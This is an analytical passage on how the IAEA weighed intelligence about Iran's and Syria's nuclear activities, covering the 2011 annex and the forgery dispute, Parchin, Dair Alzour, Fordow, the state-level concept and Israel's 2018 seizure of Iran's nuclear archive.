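The IAEA gathered some evidence itself by studying scientific publications and satellite images and interviewing people who had been involved. One was a foreign expert who, according to a member state, had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA confirmed in three separate ways, including through the man himself, that he was in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002. He went there ostensibly to help make nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds that form in explosions, and also lectured on the physics of explosions.

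The three routes established where he had been but not what he had been doing there. Sahimi (2011) writes in *The IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program* that Gareth Porter, an American journalist and historian, identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko and reported that he had never worked on weapons. Danilenko told a Russian newspaper that he was "not a nuclear physicist". His profession was making nanodiamonds, which requires skill in controlling explosions. That skill would also be useful to somebody designing an implosion bomb, so his visit is consistent with either nanodiamond work or weapons work.

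The IAEA also counted Iran's behaviour against it. Iran had confirmed some of the names, given incomplete and sometimes contradictory answers, cleared the site at Lavisan-Shian, and repeatedly declared nuclear sites only after others had discovered them. This record justified distrust of Iran's denials, but it is less useful for testing a particular document, because a state's past dishonesty makes every accusation against it more believable, including false ones.

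The IAEA concluded that the information was "overall, credible", meaning that it deserved belief and Iran had to answer it, although some of the documents could be false. The IAEA did not claim to have proved that Iran had built a weapon or decided to build one. Zenko, in *Iran's Nuclear Program and the IAEA*, pointed out that the agency's statute does not authorise it to judge what a country's leaders intend.

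Two years earlier, under ElBaradei, the IAEA had said in a press statement, *Recent Media Report on Iran* (2009), that it had "no concrete proof" that Iran had or had ever had a nuclear weapons programme. This did not strictly contradict the annex, since information can be credible without amounting to proof, but a reader who compared the two would have thought that the IAEA had become much more confident. It had received more evidence since 2009, and its new director general was more willing to publish it.

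### Ten suppliers or one

The IAEA described its sources as varied and independent. A hypothetical example shows how much independence matters. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a state has tested a bomb component. Three governments then each report the test, and each report is three times as likely to arrive if the test happened as if it did not.

A chance of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9. If the three reports are independent, the inspector multiplies the odds by three for each of them:

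1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/9 = 3/1

Odds of 3 to 1 mean that the charge is now 75 per cent likely. But suppose that one government heard the story from a defector and passed it to the other two, which sent it on under their own names. The inspector has then received only one piece of evidence and should multiply by three only once:

1/9 × 3 = 3/9 = 1/3

The charge is now only 25 per cent likely, although the inspector has a letter from each of three governments. Ten independent reports would make it practically certain, but ten copies of one report would still leave it at 25 per cent.

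An inspectorate can't easily tell whether matching intelligence reports come from independent sources. Friendly intelligence services exchange reports, and two of them may not realise that they are paying the same informant. The IAEA could ask suppliers where their information came from, but a supplier that refused to answer could still be telling the truth. Agreement between different kinds of evidence is more reliable, since a travel record and a satellite image are unlikely to come from the same informant.

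The figure of "more than ten member states" also covered the annex as a whole, and often far fewer states had reported a particular claim. Slavin (2011), a journalist, noted that the evidence for work before 2003 was substantial but that the sourcing for later work was thin. One unnamed state had reported that Iran continued after 2004 to work on a neutron initiator, the part that starts the chain reaction, and two had reported that Iran modelled a nuclear device on computers in 2008 and 2009. In the invented example, one report raises the chance to 25 per cent and two independent reports raise it to 50 per cent. Accusing Iran of still working on a bomb had far more serious consequences than accusing it of past work, but there was less evidence for it.

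Sahimi complained that the IAEA did not name the states or explain how and when they had obtained their information. Without these details, nobody outside the agency could check that the sources were independent. The states were very unlikely to agree to publication of these details, so readers of the annex had to trust the IAEA about the sources' independence, which was the most important point.

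### The case for forgery

IAEA staff disagreed about the documents. Olli Heinonen, who ran the agency's safeguards department, supported them and used them to make a chart of the secret project, which he showed to member states in February 2008. IPS's *ElBaradei Foes Leak Stories to Pressure His Hand on Iran* (2009) quoted a diplomatic source close to the agency as saying that ElBaradei had never endorsed the documents because they did not meet his standards of evidence. According to Common Dreams (2009), some officials wanted the IAEA to declare that it could not affirm the documents' authenticity.

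Porter (2009), in *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged*, made the most detailed public case for the doubters. Soltanieh had told him that the supposedly top secret papers carried no security markings, and that letters from defence ministry officials lacked government seals. An anonymous senior IAEA official confirmed that the markings were missing but said this was "not a killer argument", because the suppliers might have removed them.

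An intelligence service could have a good reason to remove markings from a secret document, even if they helped to prove it authentic. The markings may include a copy number or a distribution list, which would help Iran to find the leak. Porter could not see why a service would remove them. His criticism of the IAEA for not knowing whether the originals had carried markings was stronger, because the agency could have asked. By November 2011 it had at least questioned the supplier about its forensic tests.

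His other main exhibit was a May 2003 letter from an engineering firm to Kimia Maadan, the company that had supposedly worked on green salt. The letter had nothing to do with green salt, but somebody had written notes on the supplier's copy mentioning people whom other documents linked to the secret project. Iran then produced the original, which had no notes. According to Soltanieh, Nackaerts's team accepted it as authentic when he showed it to them in January 2008.

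Porter concluded that an outside agency had forged the notes. The IAEA official suggested that Iran might have whited them out, or that there had been two originals, one of which the sender had kept. The second suggestion is plausible, because offices often hold more than one copy of a letter and people write notes on only one. Porter rightly objected that the IAEA could have asked the engineering firm whether it had another copy, but apparently had not.

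The IAEA argued that the letter showed a direct link between the documents and Iran. It did, but it proved only that the supplier's source had obtained at least one real Iranian letter. That makes it unlikely that somebody abroad invented the whole collection. It does not authenticate the notes, which were the only incriminating part, and a consistency check may miss forged notes on a real letter. Common Dreams overstated the evidence when it called the original without the notes "hard evidence" of fraud, since nobody has shown who wrote them.

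Porter contrasted this with the Niger case, in which the IAEA had compared the suspect papers with genuine correspondence. He had a point about the agency's lack of curiosity, but such a comparison was harder in Iran. Niger's government had supplied ordinary official letters, whereas testing the alleged studies would have required genuine secret letters from Iran's defence ministry, which only Iran could provide. Soltanieh could have supported his complaint about the missing seals by showing the IAEA a few harmless secret letters that had them.

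Some doubts concerned the quality of the engineering. Porter cited a 2006 Washington Post report that Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, had simulated the re-entry vehicle designs and concluded that none would have worked. Real engineers also produce designs that fail, which is why they revise them, so this result need not mean that the designs came from an incompetent forger. A forger with a government's resources could also have copied a design that worked.

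Sahimi accused Amano of turning the IAEA into a political instrument and pointed to reports that he had visited the White House shortly before the annex appeared. Amano's conduct made such criticism easier, but it does not explain why the agency withdrew or weakened several of its own suspicions four years later, when he was still director general.

### Parchin

The best-known on-site check of the accusations was at Parchin, a military complex southeast of Tehran where Iran has made conventional ammunition for decades. In the early 2000s a member state told the IAEA that Iran was testing high explosives there, possibly with nuclear material. Iran allowed two visits in 2005. Inspectors went to several areas the IAEA had chosen from satellite images and found nothing relevant.

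The inspectors had probably looked in the wrong places. Member states later reported that in 2000 Iran had installed a large steel chamber at Parchin for explosive experiments and had then put up a building around it. None of the areas the IAEA had chosen in 2005 included this building. The tip had been precise enough to justify a visit to Parchin but had not identified the building, and critics could now say that inspectors had already been to the site twice.

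The later information was much better, and the IAEA could check parts of it. Commercial satellite images were consistent with the description, including an earth bank between the building and its neighbour that would have shielded against a blast. A publication by the foreign expert helped to confirm the chamber's dimensions and date. The chamber could contain the detonation of up to 70 kilograms of high explosive. Iran could have used it to test how explosives compress a dummy bomb core without scattering traces over the site.

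In November 2011 the IAEA described the chamber, the building and the earth bank in its annex, which leaked to the press at once. The agency asked for access to the location in February 2012, so Iran had about three months to work out which building interested the inspectors. Iran then kept them out for another three years and seven months.

The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) describes the changes that satellites recorded in the meantime. Iran appeared to have shrouded the main building, removed or refurbished its outer walls and replaced part of the roof. Large amounts of liquid ran out of the building. Iran also demolished five other structures nearby and scraped and landscaped the ground over a wide area.

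The inspectors finally got access under a "road-map" that Amano signed with Iran in July 2015, which set a timetable for settling all remaining questions by the end of the year. Amano and his head of safeguards entered the building on 20 September. They saw no chamber, but they did see an oddly shaped floor, an incomplete ventilation system and signs of recent refurbishment. The IAEA also had samples from the location, and said it had confirmed where they came from and kept control of them afterwards.

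Iran claimed that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. The laboratory found neither explosives nor the chemicals used to make them. It did find two particles of natural uranium that seemed to have been chemically processed, but these were too few to show that nuclear material had been used there. When Iran disputed the old satellite images with an aerial photograph of its own, the IAEA bought more images, which supported the earlier signs of a large cylinder at the location in the summer of 2000.

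The IAEA concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account of the building. The images are the best evidence for this conclusion, because Iran could no longer change them. The clean samples are harder to interpret, because rebuilding thorough enough to remove the traces of explosive tests could also have removed the traces of stored chemicals. The samples therefore do little to show which of the two accounts is true.

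The rebuilding is suspicious because, if the building had been only a storeroom, Iran would have gained a great deal by opening it to inspectors in 2012. But Parchin is an ammunition complex, so Iran could have been hiding conventional weapons work. In its assessment, the IAEA said only that Iran's activities had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened there. In 1991, a three-day delay had given Iraq enough time to empty the barracks at Abu Ghraib. At Parchin, the inspectors arrived after more than three and a half years and could establish little more than that the cylinder was no longer in the building.

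### The final assessment

The road-map also let the IAEA carry out some of the tests it had proposed in 2008. In October 2015 inspectors visited two of the three workshops described in the Project 111 papers and saw a video of the outside of the third, which had closed. They confirmed that these were the workshops in the papers and that their features and equipment matched the descriptions. The papers were evidently based on close knowledge of the workshops, which makes a foreign invention less likely but does not show that the workshops had made parts for a nuclear warhead.

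The IAEA also tested Iran's claim that it had developed fast detonators to prevent accidents with conventional explosives. In 2014 Iran listed five such accidents, but the IAEA found that they did not fit the timing of the programme and were unrelated to it. Iran then listed six more, which did fit the timing, though at least one appeared not to involve a detonator. Iran's explanation is not very convincing, because it had to offer a second list of accidents to support it. But the IAEA accepted that civilian and conventional military use of such detonators was growing, a point it had stressed less in 2011.

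The IAEA also cleared up a suspicion raised by its own measurements. Member states had reported that kilograms of uranium metal were available to the secret project. In August 2011 inspectors measured the uranium metal and waste at a laboratory in Tehran and found 19.8 kilograms less than the 270.7 kilograms Iran had declared. The IAEA re-examined the figures in 2014 and decided that the difference was within the uncertainty of the accounts and measurements. It could not rule out that the project had a small quantity of uranium, but nothing showed that it did.

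In December 2015 the IAEA reported its conclusions on each of the subjects in the annex. The main ones were as follows.

| Subject | What the IAEA had reported in 2011 | What it concluded in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Green salt | Part of a plan for a secret supply of uranium | Technically flawed and worse than the process Iran already had; no sign of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had since declared |
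| Bomb design from a smuggling network | Iran may have received one | No activity that could be traced directly to it |
| Explosives technology | Fast detonators and a system for setting off a charge evenly | Relevant to a nuclear weapon, but also to other uses |
| Computer modelling of a bomb | Studies in 2008 and 2009 | Took place before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, but was incomplete and fragmented |
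| Neutron initiator | Work that may have continued after 2004 | One of the indicators was weaker than previously thought |
| Missile payload | Detailed engineering studies | Two workshops existed as described; no other new information |
| Firing system and preparations for a test | Documents and practical trials | No new information |

The IAEA judged overall that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 to do work relevant to a nuclear bomb, and that some activities had continued afterwards without coordination. The work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. The agency had no credible sign of such work after 2009, and none that Iran had diverted nuclear material to it.

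In 2015 the IAEA upheld only some of the claims about later work. It had warned in 2011 that some activities might still be going on, but it now withdrew this suspicion for the years after 2009. Its overall conclusions left out the neutron initiator, on which a single state had reported continued work after 2004. It did state as its own assessment that Iran had done the computer modelling, which two states had reported.

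Part of the support for the modelling came from published Iranian research, in which the IAEA noticed some wording and figures that matched the studies supplied by member states. A scientist who writes a secret study and a public paper may well reuse his own sentences, but a forger could also have copied them from the paper. The IAEA did not publish the dates, which would help to decide between these explanations because a forger could not copy from a paper that had not yet appeared.

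The IAEA had to correct even small details. In 2011 it reported that Iran had carried out its large explosive experiment "in the region of Marivan", an area in western Iran. In 2015 it corrected this to a location called "Marivan". Inspectors acting on the first version could have searched the wrong part of the country and found nothing.

During the 2015 talks, Iran confirmed much of what the IAEA knew about the organisations involved but still denied that they had belonged to a weapons programme. The IAEA did not say whether the alleged studies documentation as a whole was authentic. Its only progress since 2011 on the missile payload, the subject that pointed most clearly to a bomb, was visiting the workshops.

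The road-map required Amano to give the Board his assessment by 15 December 2015, and the Board then closed the item without settling whether the documents were genuine. Israel reopened that question in 2018 when it seized a large archive of Iranian files.

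## 2007–2014: intelligence withheld and the dispute over its use

While the IAEA argued with Iran about copies of the alleged studies, governments kept other intelligence from the agency. It learned of a suspected reactor in Syria only after Israel had bombed it. The United States, Britain and France watched Iran build a hidden enrichment plant for some time before they disclosed it.

### The reactor at Dair Alzour

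In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, a site in eastern Syria also called al-Kibar. The public learned of the site only because of the attack, according to ABC News' *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad* (2026). The United States briefed the IAEA about the site in April 2008, seven months after the attack. Israel did not publicly admit destroying the building until March 2018, according to the IAEA (2025).

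Israel had practical reasons not to tell the IAEA about the site before the attack. The agency would have had to name the site when it asked for access, and Syria could then have strengthened its air defences or kept the inspectors waiting while it finished the reactor. North Korea had kept inspectors away from its two suspected waste stores in the same way. Israel also had to attack before the reactor was running, because the fuel would then become intensely radioactive and bombing it could contaminate the surrounding land.

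The silence after the attack is harder to defend. Syria already knew that somebody had found the building, so the main secret left to protect was how it had been found. Silence made it easier for Bashar al-Assad, Syria's president, to ignore the attack instead of retaliating, but it also gave Syria seven months to clear the site before the IAEA heard the allegation.

*Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Syria refused the agency's first request for access in 2008. Inspectors reached the site that June and took samples, which contained particles of processed natural uranium. They could probably have recognised a reactor by sight if the building had still been standing, but Israel had bombed it and Syria had levelled the site, leaving them with a few particles. Syria said the uranium came from the Israeli missiles, denied any undeclared nuclear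 work and obstructed the agency's later enquiries.

In May 2011 the IAEA told its Board that the building at Dair Alzour was very likely a reactor, which Syria should have declared. The Board found Syria in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations and reported it to the Security Council, but Syria still gave no explanation. In 2024, the last year of Assad's rule, inspectors took samples at three places that the IAEA considered functionally related to Dair Alzour. The Arms Control Association (2025) reported that they found many particles of processed natural uranium at one of these places. Some were consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step towards reactor fuel.

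Assad fell that December, and in June 2025 his successors promised the IAEA unrestricted access. On 17 July 2026 they wrote to the agency about another site, which Syria had never declared. Rafael Grossi said inspectors had to "tear down walls" and go through narrow passages to reach the material hidden there (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the inspectors confirmed about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, of which 55 tonnes were fuel rods. They also saw a store of graphite, which slows neutrons in some natural-uranium reactors. At Dair Alzour, excavation had uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor's.

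The IAEA reported in September 2026 that Assad's government had been building a reactor and had made the fuel for it in Syria. The fuel is the best evidence of a reactor, because a state has hardly any use for 55 tonnes of natural uranium fuel rods without one, whereas some other industrial plant might have needed the cooling equipment. Syria's new rulers had an obvious interest in exposing Assad's government, but they could not easily have manufactured the rods to do so. Grossi said the reactor was "almost completed" and of a type that could produce material for nuclear weapons very efficiently, but that the intentions of Assad's government "cannot be judged" (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*).

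The American accusation was therefore right, but the inspectors needed 18 years to confirm it. The fuel was outside safeguards for all that time, which included a civil war. Intelligence had located the reactor, but the inspectors reached the fuel because Syria wrote to them. Even in August 2026, American officials seem to have been wrong about what Syria had found. According to Davenport, they said it was yellowcake, a concentrate of uranium ore, but the inspectors found metal.

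Some questions about the reactor may never be answered. Arab News' *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* reported that Grossi thought it "very possible" that the Syrian authorities had set off explosions of their own to hinder an investigation. He also said that nobody had asked him to look further into suspected North Korean help. On 9 September 2026 the Board resolved, without objection, that Syria was no longer in non-compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*. In 2007 inspectors could have asked the people building the reactor where the material had come from. Britain supported the 2026 resolution but still wanted to know this, according to Farrey's statement on its behalf, *Syria* (2026).

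### Fordow

In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. A few days earlier Iran had told the IAEA in a letter that it was building a second enrichment plant, perhaps because it had realised that the plant had been discovered. Inspectors visited in October, before Iran had begun to enrich uranium there.

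Waiting protected the three governments' sources and gave them time to be sure of what they were seeing. A new tunnel in a mountain could be a bunker, a missile store or many other things. If they had accused Iran while it was still digging, Iran could have put something harmless in the tunnel, looked for the leak and built the plant elsewhere. The search of the Yinhe had shown how much damage a wrong accusation could do.

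Meanwhile, the inspectors were checking Iran's declared plants and reporting to the Board without knowing about another one. They also missed the early stages of construction, when they could have compared the work with Iran's plans and asked who was supplying the equipment. But they lost much less than in Syria. The plant was intact and unfinished, so they could examine it and set up monitoring before any uranium arrived. The governments could wait until Iran was close to starting the plant without losing that opportunity, although they had to trust their own estimate of when that would be.

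The secrecy also harmed diplomacy with Russia, whose help the three governments needed to put pressure on Iran. Russia sat on the IAEA's Board and could veto any Security Council resolution. Hibbs writes that the revelation took Russia by surprise. Having just learned how much others had kept from it, Russia had a reason to be wary of the next disclosure, and it soon began to question the IAEA's whole use of intelligence.

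### Whether secrecy brings in more intelligence

Governments might share more intelligence, and share it sooner, if they trusted the inspectorate to keep it secret. Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* sets out the theory behind this idea. Its "incrimination benefit" is what a state gains when its disclosure gets a violator stopped or punished. Its "adaptation cost" is the harm the state suffers when others respond by changing their behaviour, for example by switching telephones or moving a site underground. If nobody can adapt, or if the secret is about to come out anyway, disclosure does the state little harm and it faces no dilemma.

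A made-up example shows how an inspectorate could change the decision. Suppose a government puts the benefit of exposing a secret plant at 10 points and the harm from publishing its evidence at 15, so it says nothing. If telling a few inspectors in confidence would do only 4 points of harm, and their work would still achieve most of the benefit, the government will tell them. The inspectorate's secrecy does not have to be perfect, because the harm only has to be smaller than the benefit. An official at one international organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. The systems were still useful because they kept almost everyone else out.

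Governments have two other ways to limit the damage, but both work badly. They can publish their conclusions and remove the details, but a government that makes an accusation usually has a stake in the outcome, and without the details others cannot tell whether it is manipulating them. Or they can show the raw intelligence only to close allies, but a majority on the IAEA's Board requires other countries' votes too. Carnegie and Carson suggest that American leaders might trust Britain and Australia with such material but also need the votes of countries like Ghana and Estonia.

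An inspectorate can bridge this gap by receiving the evidence and keeping it secure, checking whether it is sound, and then publishing its conclusions without the sensitive details. Besides good security, it needs a reputation for impartial technical work, because other governments have to accept its conclusions without seeing all the evidence. Carnegie and Carson argue that an organisation handling sensitive information should work more like a bank vault, whereas most scholars had praised international organisations for spreading information.

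Carnegie and Carson tested the argument on the IAEA in their 2019 article on the disclosure dilemma. They compiled new data on intelligence disclosures to the agency and analysed what they describe as all cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the IAEA became better able to protect intelligence, governments shared more of it with the agency and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

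The first result is plausible, but intelligence sharing is hard to measure because both sides try to hide it. Carnegie and Carson's replication data include files from the IAEA, the CIA's public reading room, the American national archives and two research collections in Washington. These files will tend to show American disclosures better than Israeli or French ones, and old disclosures better than recent ones. If governments also became more willing to declassify or talk about their dealings with the IAEA, recorded sharing would rise even if actual sharing did not.

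Cause and effect are also difficult to separate. According to Hibbs, the IAEA built up its system for handling outside information over the two decades after the 1991 Gulf War. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme had frightened governments into sharing more and made the agency keener to ask. Better protection may have encouraged governments to share information, but receiving more of it also gave the agency more reason to improve its protection.

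The fall in suspected facilities could have other causes as well. In the same years the IAEA learned to analyse microscopic particles, commercial companies began to sell satellite pictures, and the Additional Protocol gave inspectors access to more places. Some states also gave up their weapons programmes for reasons unrelated to the IAEA. If governments pass on more tips, the number of suspected sites should at first rise. A later decline is ambiguous, because states might fear being caught or might have become better at hiding.

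Comparing nuclear facilities with weapons that the IAEA's reforms could not have affected would help test the explanation. In an invented example, suspected nuclear facilities fall from 20 to 12 in the decade after a reform, while suspected chemical weapons plants fall from 20 to 14. If the same general trends affected both, they would account for six of the eight fewer nuclear facilities, leaving at most two that the reform could explain. The comparison would be imperfect because the Chemical Weapons Convention introduced its own inspections in 1997. But without some such comparison, the lower number of nuclear facilities is weak evidence for the benefits of secrecy.

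Dair Alzour shows a limit of the theory. By 2007 the IAEA had years of experience in protecting intelligence, but Israel still told it nothing, because Israel wanted the reactor destroyed and an inspection could have interfered. Better protection of intelligence at the IAEA would not have changed that. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that states may have other aims, such as using what they know as leverage in private talks, but leave these out of the theory to keep it simple.

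Governments may also stay silent to protect the rules themselves. Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* argues that exposing violations can weaken an agreement, because members learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened by the cheats. Governments that understand this will choose which violations to publicise. A confidential inspectorate can help them only up to a point, since it eventually has to report a serious violation to its members.

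Confidentiality also gives influence to the governments that supply intelligence, as Carnegie and Carson themselves point out. Suppose that five states have each hidden a nuclear site, and one government knows about all five. It tells the IAEA about the two that belong to its rivals but not about the three that belong to its friends. The inspectors check both tips honestly and confirm them, but the supplier has chosen which violators are caught. Checking each tip more carefully would not correct this bias, because it comes from what the supplier withholds.

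The secrecy also conflicts with openness, which Carnegie and Carson call a goal of the international system. If an inspectorate keeps too much secret to protect the states that supply its intelligence, other members can stop believing it.

### The state-level concept

Around 2012 this tension turned into an open dispute about how the IAEA planned its inspections. The agency had traditionally based its plans mainly on the nuclear material and facilities that a state declared, so two states with similar facilities could expect similar inspections. Under its new "state-level concept", it would look at each country as a whole, use all the information relevant to safeguards and adjust its inspections accordingly. That information included published research, satellite images, trade data and information from other governments.

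The agency had good reasons for the change. Hibbs notes that several states had hidden nuclear work from inspectors, and that governments would not pay for a bigger inspectorate even though nuclear activity was growing worldwide. With a fixed budget, an inspectorate can look harder for hidden sites only if it spends less time on places that give it little cause for concern.

But the agency explained the change badly. Hibbs writes that its technical experts coined a succession of labels, including "information-driven safeguards", "integrated safeguards" and two nearly identical terms that began with "State-Level". Many member states lost track of what these meant, but understood that each country would get its own inspection plan and could not negotiate it. In September 2012 they asked Yukiya Amano to explain the system to the Board the following year.

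Russia was the most important critic. Its diplomats had been calling the new approach "intelligence-driven", a hostile twist on the agency's own term. Russia had objected to the 2011 annex on Iran and to how the IAEA had handled information about the former Soviet weapons scientist who had worked there. It now argued that the Board should formally approve the IAEA's plans. Hibbs thought Russia feared that bad intelligence might give the United States and its allies a pretext to interfere in countries where Russia had friends and interests. This fear was reasonable after the Niger papers, although the IAEA itself had exposed them.

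Iran went further. Its ambassador, Soltanieh, who claimed to speak for more than a hundred non-aligned countries, told the Board that Western governments wanted to use the IAEA to get into the "national security domain" of weaker states. Hibbs says that Iran had borrowed Russia's language selectively, and Iran was plainly trying to discredit the evidence against itself. But a state with no such evidence against it could still dislike that a rival's secret service might influence how often inspectors came.

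The critics gained a good example that autumn, when the Associated Press published a leaked Iranian document with calculations of a nuclear explosion's yield. The AP reported that officials from a country critical of Iran's nuclear programme had leaked it to strengthen the case against Iran. In Vienna, people speculated that the leakers were Israeli or Western officials who wanted to prevent negotiations. After talking to people who might know, Hibbs concluded that the IAEA had probably already seen the document and had debated internally whether it was genuine.

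If so, the leak shows a gap in the bank vault idea. Carnegie and Carson found that the organisations they studied rarely leaked sensitive information, but a government that gives the IAEA a document usually keeps a copy, which it can give to a reporter when that suits its policy. The agency cannot then say whether it believes the document without revealing its confidential work. Amano refused even to confirm or deny that he knew of the document. Hibbs thought Amano was right to refuse, but the refusal left the public to judge a document that outsiders could not authenticate.

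In December 2012, Amano responded to the wider criticism by saying that the changes had "basic support" but that members were asking "how far we should go". He gave the Board a fuller answer in two reports, GOV/2013/38 in August 2013 and GOV/2014/41 a year later. In the second, he assured members that the concept would create no new rights or obligations for the IAEA or states. The IAEA would apply it only within each state's existing safeguards agreement, and would use safeguards-relevant information only to carry out that agreement.

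These assurances dealt fairly well with the fear that the IAEA was quietly extending its powers. Under them, a tip from an intelligence service could influence where the agency wanted to look but did not give it the right to look there. The agency also could not use the state-level concept to get the access provided by the Additional Protocol in a state that had not accepted the protocol.

Limiting the IAEA's legal powers does little about unreliable or selective intelligence, because it does not help anyone tell a genuine document from a forged one or oblige governments to report on their friends. Hibbs observed that in critical cases the agency's credibility depended on its director general's judgement. Mohamed ElBaradei had rejected the intelligence on Iraq in 2003, and Amano had accepted the intelligence on Iran in 2011. Member states could reasonably want something firmer to rely on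 than one official's judgement.

If the IAEA had met Russia's demand to disclose the sources of its outside information, it would have lost some of its suppliers. A more realistic rule would have required every formal accusation to rest partly on evidence the agency had gathered itself, as its case against North Korea did in 1993. This would have protected the suppliers and given the accused state evidence it could examine. But it would also have made the IAEA more cautious in the 2011 annex, where the claim that Iran had continued work on a neutron initiator depended on a report from a single government.

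## Iran, 2018–2019: the seized archive and the first site it led to

In 2018 Israel produced documents on Iran's weapons programme and announced on television that its agents had stolen them in Tehran. They contained about fifty times as many pages as the alleged studies documentation, which covered the same programme.

### The raid and the announcement

In July 2015 Iran agreed a nuclear deal with the United States and other powers. It accepted closer inspection and limits on uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. Afterwards it gathered the records of its past weapons work from sites around the country, according to *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019) by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group hostile to the deal. The foundation says Israeli intelligence began to follow the files in early 2016. They ended up in a plain warehouse in Tehran's Shorabad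 district, far from the defence ministry's known archives and without round-the-clock guards.

On the night of 31 January 2018, Mossad agents broke in and spent six and a half hours cutting open safes and removing files. They left with half a ton of paper and discs by five in the morning, two hours before the next guards were due. They could not carry everything, so they opened only the safes they expected to hold the most valuable material.

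Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, presented the haul on 30 April. It contained 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on 183 compact discs, according to the Israeli government's *PM Netanyahu presents conclusive proof of Iranian secret nuclear weapons program*. Netanyahu said that he was showing exact copies and that the originals were in "a very safe place". Israeli officials usually say the agents took about a fifth of the stored material, though the foundation gives their estimate as 20 to 50 per cent.

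Netanyahu could show Iranian documents publicly because the disclosure dilemma was much weaker than it had been for the alleged studies. The guards would have found the safes cut open the next morning, so Iran already knew that the files were gone and roughly how they had been taken. Every page came from the same theft, so showing more of them exposed nobody.

Israel still had to protect any source who had revealed the archive's location, because very few Iranian officials knew it and Iran would have had a short list of suspects. Israel did not disclose who or what had led it to the warehouse, or how its agents got half a ton of material out of the country.

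Israel also held back details of bomb designs, for fear of helping someone build one. *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) reports that Israeli officials blurred these details even for invited experts. The same concern slowed the transfer to the IAEA. Israel first wanted arrangements that would let only staff from nuclear-armed states, with the right clearances, see the design pages. The agency therefore waited months after its first briefings for the full set.

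### Who examined the files

On the day of Netanyahu's presentation, Mike Pompeo, the American secretary of state, wrote in *Iran Atomic Archive* (2018) that his government judged the documents it had reviewed to be authentic. He added that analysts would need many more months to work through the rest. Pompeo also said that Washington had known about the files for "a while", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pompeo*.

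His government also stood to benefit from the files, because it was about to leave the 2015 deal. The foundation reports that British intelligence officials considered the files genuine too. Their opinion deserves more weight, because Britain wanted to keep the deal and had no reason to welcome evidence against Iran. Britain, France, the United States and the IAEA all received complete copies, but none published its tests.

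The most open account of an examination of the archive comes from Arnold and colleagues, a group of six from Harvard's Belfer Center. One of them, Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, had once proposed giving the IAEA its own intelligence officers. The group disagreed about the merits of the nuclear deal but agreed on every finding in their report. In January 2019 they went to Israel, where senior intelligence officials briefed them and showed them copies of documents and photographs, along with a few originals. They read translations supplied by their hosts, according to Kindler's *NTI Seminar*, an account of a talk that two of them later gave.

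They acknowledged that they had seen only part of the archive and that their group included no Farsi speaker and no expert in authenticating documents. They therefore could not be certain that the material was authentic, or tell whether the pages they had not seen contained innocent explanations for some of the work. They still found "a convincing case that the archive is real", because of its scope and detail and because it matched what was publicly known about Iran's programme.

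The match with public knowledge is the weaker of these reasons. By 2018 anyone could read the IAEA's 2011 annex and its 2015 assessment, so a forger would have made the documents agree with them. The scope and detail are harder to attribute to forgery, as they had been for the alleged studies. But six visitors could not check 55,000 pages for consistency. If they had read 500, they would have seen less than 1 per cent of the paper, all of it chosen by their hosts.

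The Institute for Science and International Security obtained documents from journalists and Israeli officials and had a professional translator check Israel's translations. Even so, Albright, Heinonen and Stricker (2018) acknowledge in *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* that some of the information still needed vetting. Their only source for the minutes of several important meetings in 2003 was an Israeli slide with quotations in English. Olli Heinonen had championed the alleged studies when he ran the IAEA's safeguards department. He knew the subject better than almost anyone, but he had already made up his mind about the earlier documents.

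### Custody, selection and Iran's denial

Iran's mission to the UN dismissed the whole story, according to Arnold and colleagues, calling it "laughably absurd" that Iran would leave sensitive information in "some random warehouse in Tehran". The objection is understandable but weak, because a guarded building draws attention, and in the Israeli account Iran chose an inconspicuous one for that reason.

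A better objection would have been that nobody outside Israel could vouch for how the files were handled after the raid. In 1991 the inspectors in the Baghdad car park had collected the papers themselves and refused to give them up, whereas in 2018 an Israeli secret service took the files from an Iranian safe, kept the originals and handed out copies. Judging the files authentic overall would not have exposed a few forged pages among 55,000 real ones.

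The way Iran kept the files offers some protection against this. According to Israeli officials, Iran had arranged and indexed the documents in hundreds of binders, while the discs were less orderly and contained repeats. A forger would have had to make each false page fit the index and check the discs for other versions of it. Some binders held official correspondence between Iran and the IAEA, which the agency could compare with its own files. A match would authenticate those binders, but not the ones about bomb design. The IAEA has not said whether it made these comparisons.

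Iran was in the best position to check the seized documents for forgeries, because it presumably still had the rest of the archive. In 2008, when the supplier's copy of a letter carried incriminating notes, Iran had produced the original. It could not do this again without admitting that the archive existed, so by denying everything it gave up the chance to expose any single forgery.

Even genuine documents can mislead if others have been left out. Selection began in the warehouse, where the agents took 55,000 pages in six and a half hours, or about 140 a minute. They cannot have read them at that speed and must have chosen by the safe or the binder. Israeli officials believed that the haul gave a reasonably complete picture because it included documents about managing the whole programme. That is plausible for the programme's structure. But agents looking for the most valuable files would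 not take a representative sample, and they may have left behind a memo cancelling a project in a safe they did not open.

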